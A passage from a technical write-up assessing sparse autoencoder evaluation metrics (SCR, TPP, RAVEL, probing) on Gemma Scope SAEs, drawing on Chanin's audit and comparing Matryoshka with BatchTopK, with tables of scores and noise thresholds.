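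The evidence on SCR is more mixed than the recommendation to avoid it suggests. With 10 deletions, its correlation is as high as that of some probing settings, and the correlation stays positive up to 20 deletions. But when Chanin built a perfect SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths, SCR with 10 deletions ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The correlations with many deletions may be negative because some SAEs need only a few. If a single latent holds all the information about gender, deleting it removes the bias, and the other 499 deletions can only destroy information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads gender over 300 latents would benefit from those extra deletions. Scores for a real SAE show the harm from deleting too much. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists SCR separately for two directions of bias removal, and in one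 of them the score is 0.33 with 5 deletions and −0.02 with 500. The negative score means that the deletions left the classifier slightly less accurate than the biased one.

The correlations also depend on the artificial data. SCR with 10 deletions had correlations of 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 on three variants of SynthSAEBench. Chanin takes this as evidence that SCR is unreliable, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and moving one of five from first place to last lowers a perfect correlation to zero. TPP's correlations were higher on the variants (0.65 to 0.77) than on the standard data, but the variant figures include the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which are easier to tell apart.

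### What a shuffled decoder changes

Another control keeps the encoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE but shuffles its decoder, so that each latent fires at the right times and writes another latent's direction. Chanin compared it with the original SAE and with one that had random weights and the same L0, using a shortened version of some tests:

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
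|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, so the shuffling made no difference. The same was true of sae-probes, the measure that did best in the audit. An architecture could lead on all three and still have poor decoder directions, which steering uses. SCR and TPP detect the damage, so dropping them leaves RAVEL as the only one of the six measures that tests the decoder.

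### Two Gemma Scope SAEs compared

The audit's tables can also be used to check the claim that wider dictionaries score worse. They cover two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with five evaluations each. The thresholds below are calculated from both SAEs' standard deviations with the formula for five runs.

| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
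| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.037 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.019 |
| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.138 | 0.094 | −0.044 | 0.034 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 | 0.010 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 | 0.003 |

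The fall in SCR is far larger than the noise, and the rise in interpretability is also reliable. The fall in TPP with 10 deletions could be due to chance. With only one run of each SAE, the falls in TPP with 50 deletions and in the original probing test would also have been within the noise.

The wider SAE scores lower on the original probing test but not on the other probing measure. The original test uses far fewer datasets, so the drop may be specific to the concepts it covers.

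These tables also make it possible to compare SCR when four times as many latents are deleted from the larger SAE, a more direct test that SAEBench's own check on SCR did not include. SCR is 0.215 with 5 deletions from the smaller SAE and 0.263 with 20 from the larger. With 20 deletions from the smaller and about 80 from the larger, it is roughly 0.36 for both (the larger SAE's score is interpolated between 50 and 100 deletions). For this pair, the larger SAE therefore seems to have a lower SCR score because a concept takes up more of its latents, not because the concept is harder to remove once enough of them are deleted.

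The SAEs also differ in L0, though probably not by much. Neuronpedia lists 80.5 for the smaller SAE, and its configuration for the larger one gives 72. A gap of about 10% is unlikely to explain a 39% fall in SCR. However, the audit reports 124.7 for the smaller SAE, perhaps because it measured L0 on different text. If the true gap were as large as 125 to 72, L0 could explain more of the fall.

### Which earlier claims weaken

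Matryoshka's lead on TPP now has the least support of the leads that Karvonen and colleagues reported for it. The noise in a TPP score can exceed the score itself, and it is unclear what a high score means. A lead that recurred at every L0 would be hard to attribute to noise, but the second problem would remain.

Matryoshka's SCR lead is probably not noise. A margin of 30% to 40% on a typical score of 0.26 is about 0.08 to 0.10, well above the single-run threshold of about 0.03. It is less certain what the lead shows about the latents, since SCR can rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. The size of the lead also depends on training length. With 20 deletions and an L0 of 50, it grew during training because BatchTopK's SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens while Matryoshka's rose by 0.008.

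The audit makes it harder to interpret why Matryoshka led on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M. Reseed noise alone probably did not hide a lead on Pythia, since SCR does not appear to be noisier on small models. With 20 deletions, its standard deviation was 0.004 on GPT-2 small, which is about as small as Pythia-160M, compared with 0.008 and 0.011 for the two Gemma SAEs. Since it is unclear what SCR measures, the difference between Pythia and Gemma is weak evidence that model size changes which architecture is best.

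The audit also weakens claims that SCR and TPP scores get worse in wider dictionaries. Part of the argument for giving Matryoshka's inner levels less weight relies on TPP, so that part is weaker too.

Other findings do not rely on SCR or TPP. These include ReLU's last place on the frontier, the increase in absorption with dictionary size, Kantamneni and colleagues' probing results, and all the steering tests. Matryoshka's low absorption and its lead on RAVEL are also unaffected, and RAVEL's average passed the noise and training tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's disputed finding that Matryoshka matches known features best does not use either score.

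In their survey, Shi and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly. They also note that the audit recommends some measures it could not test against known features, including automated interpretability, which barely separates trained SAEs from partly random ones.

### Limits of the audit and later use of the scores

All the training tests use one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka uses one training run per SAE. The comparison of Matryoshka variants uses three, which Chanin calls the minimum for separating the sources of variation. Those variants were trained on 300 million tokens and might differ more clearly with longer training. The test against known features depends on one design of artificial data, which Chanin helped create.

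The audit leaves out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than general quality, and unlearning because it requires chat models. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and was lead author on the paper that introduced the absorption test, so an independent check of that test would be useful, particularly now that more of the case for Matryoshka depends on it.

Researchers have continued to use both scores that the audit rejects. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported SCR and TPP in October 2026. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used them with 2 to 100 deletions. For some deletion counts in that range, the audit found that both scores fell as SAEs trained.
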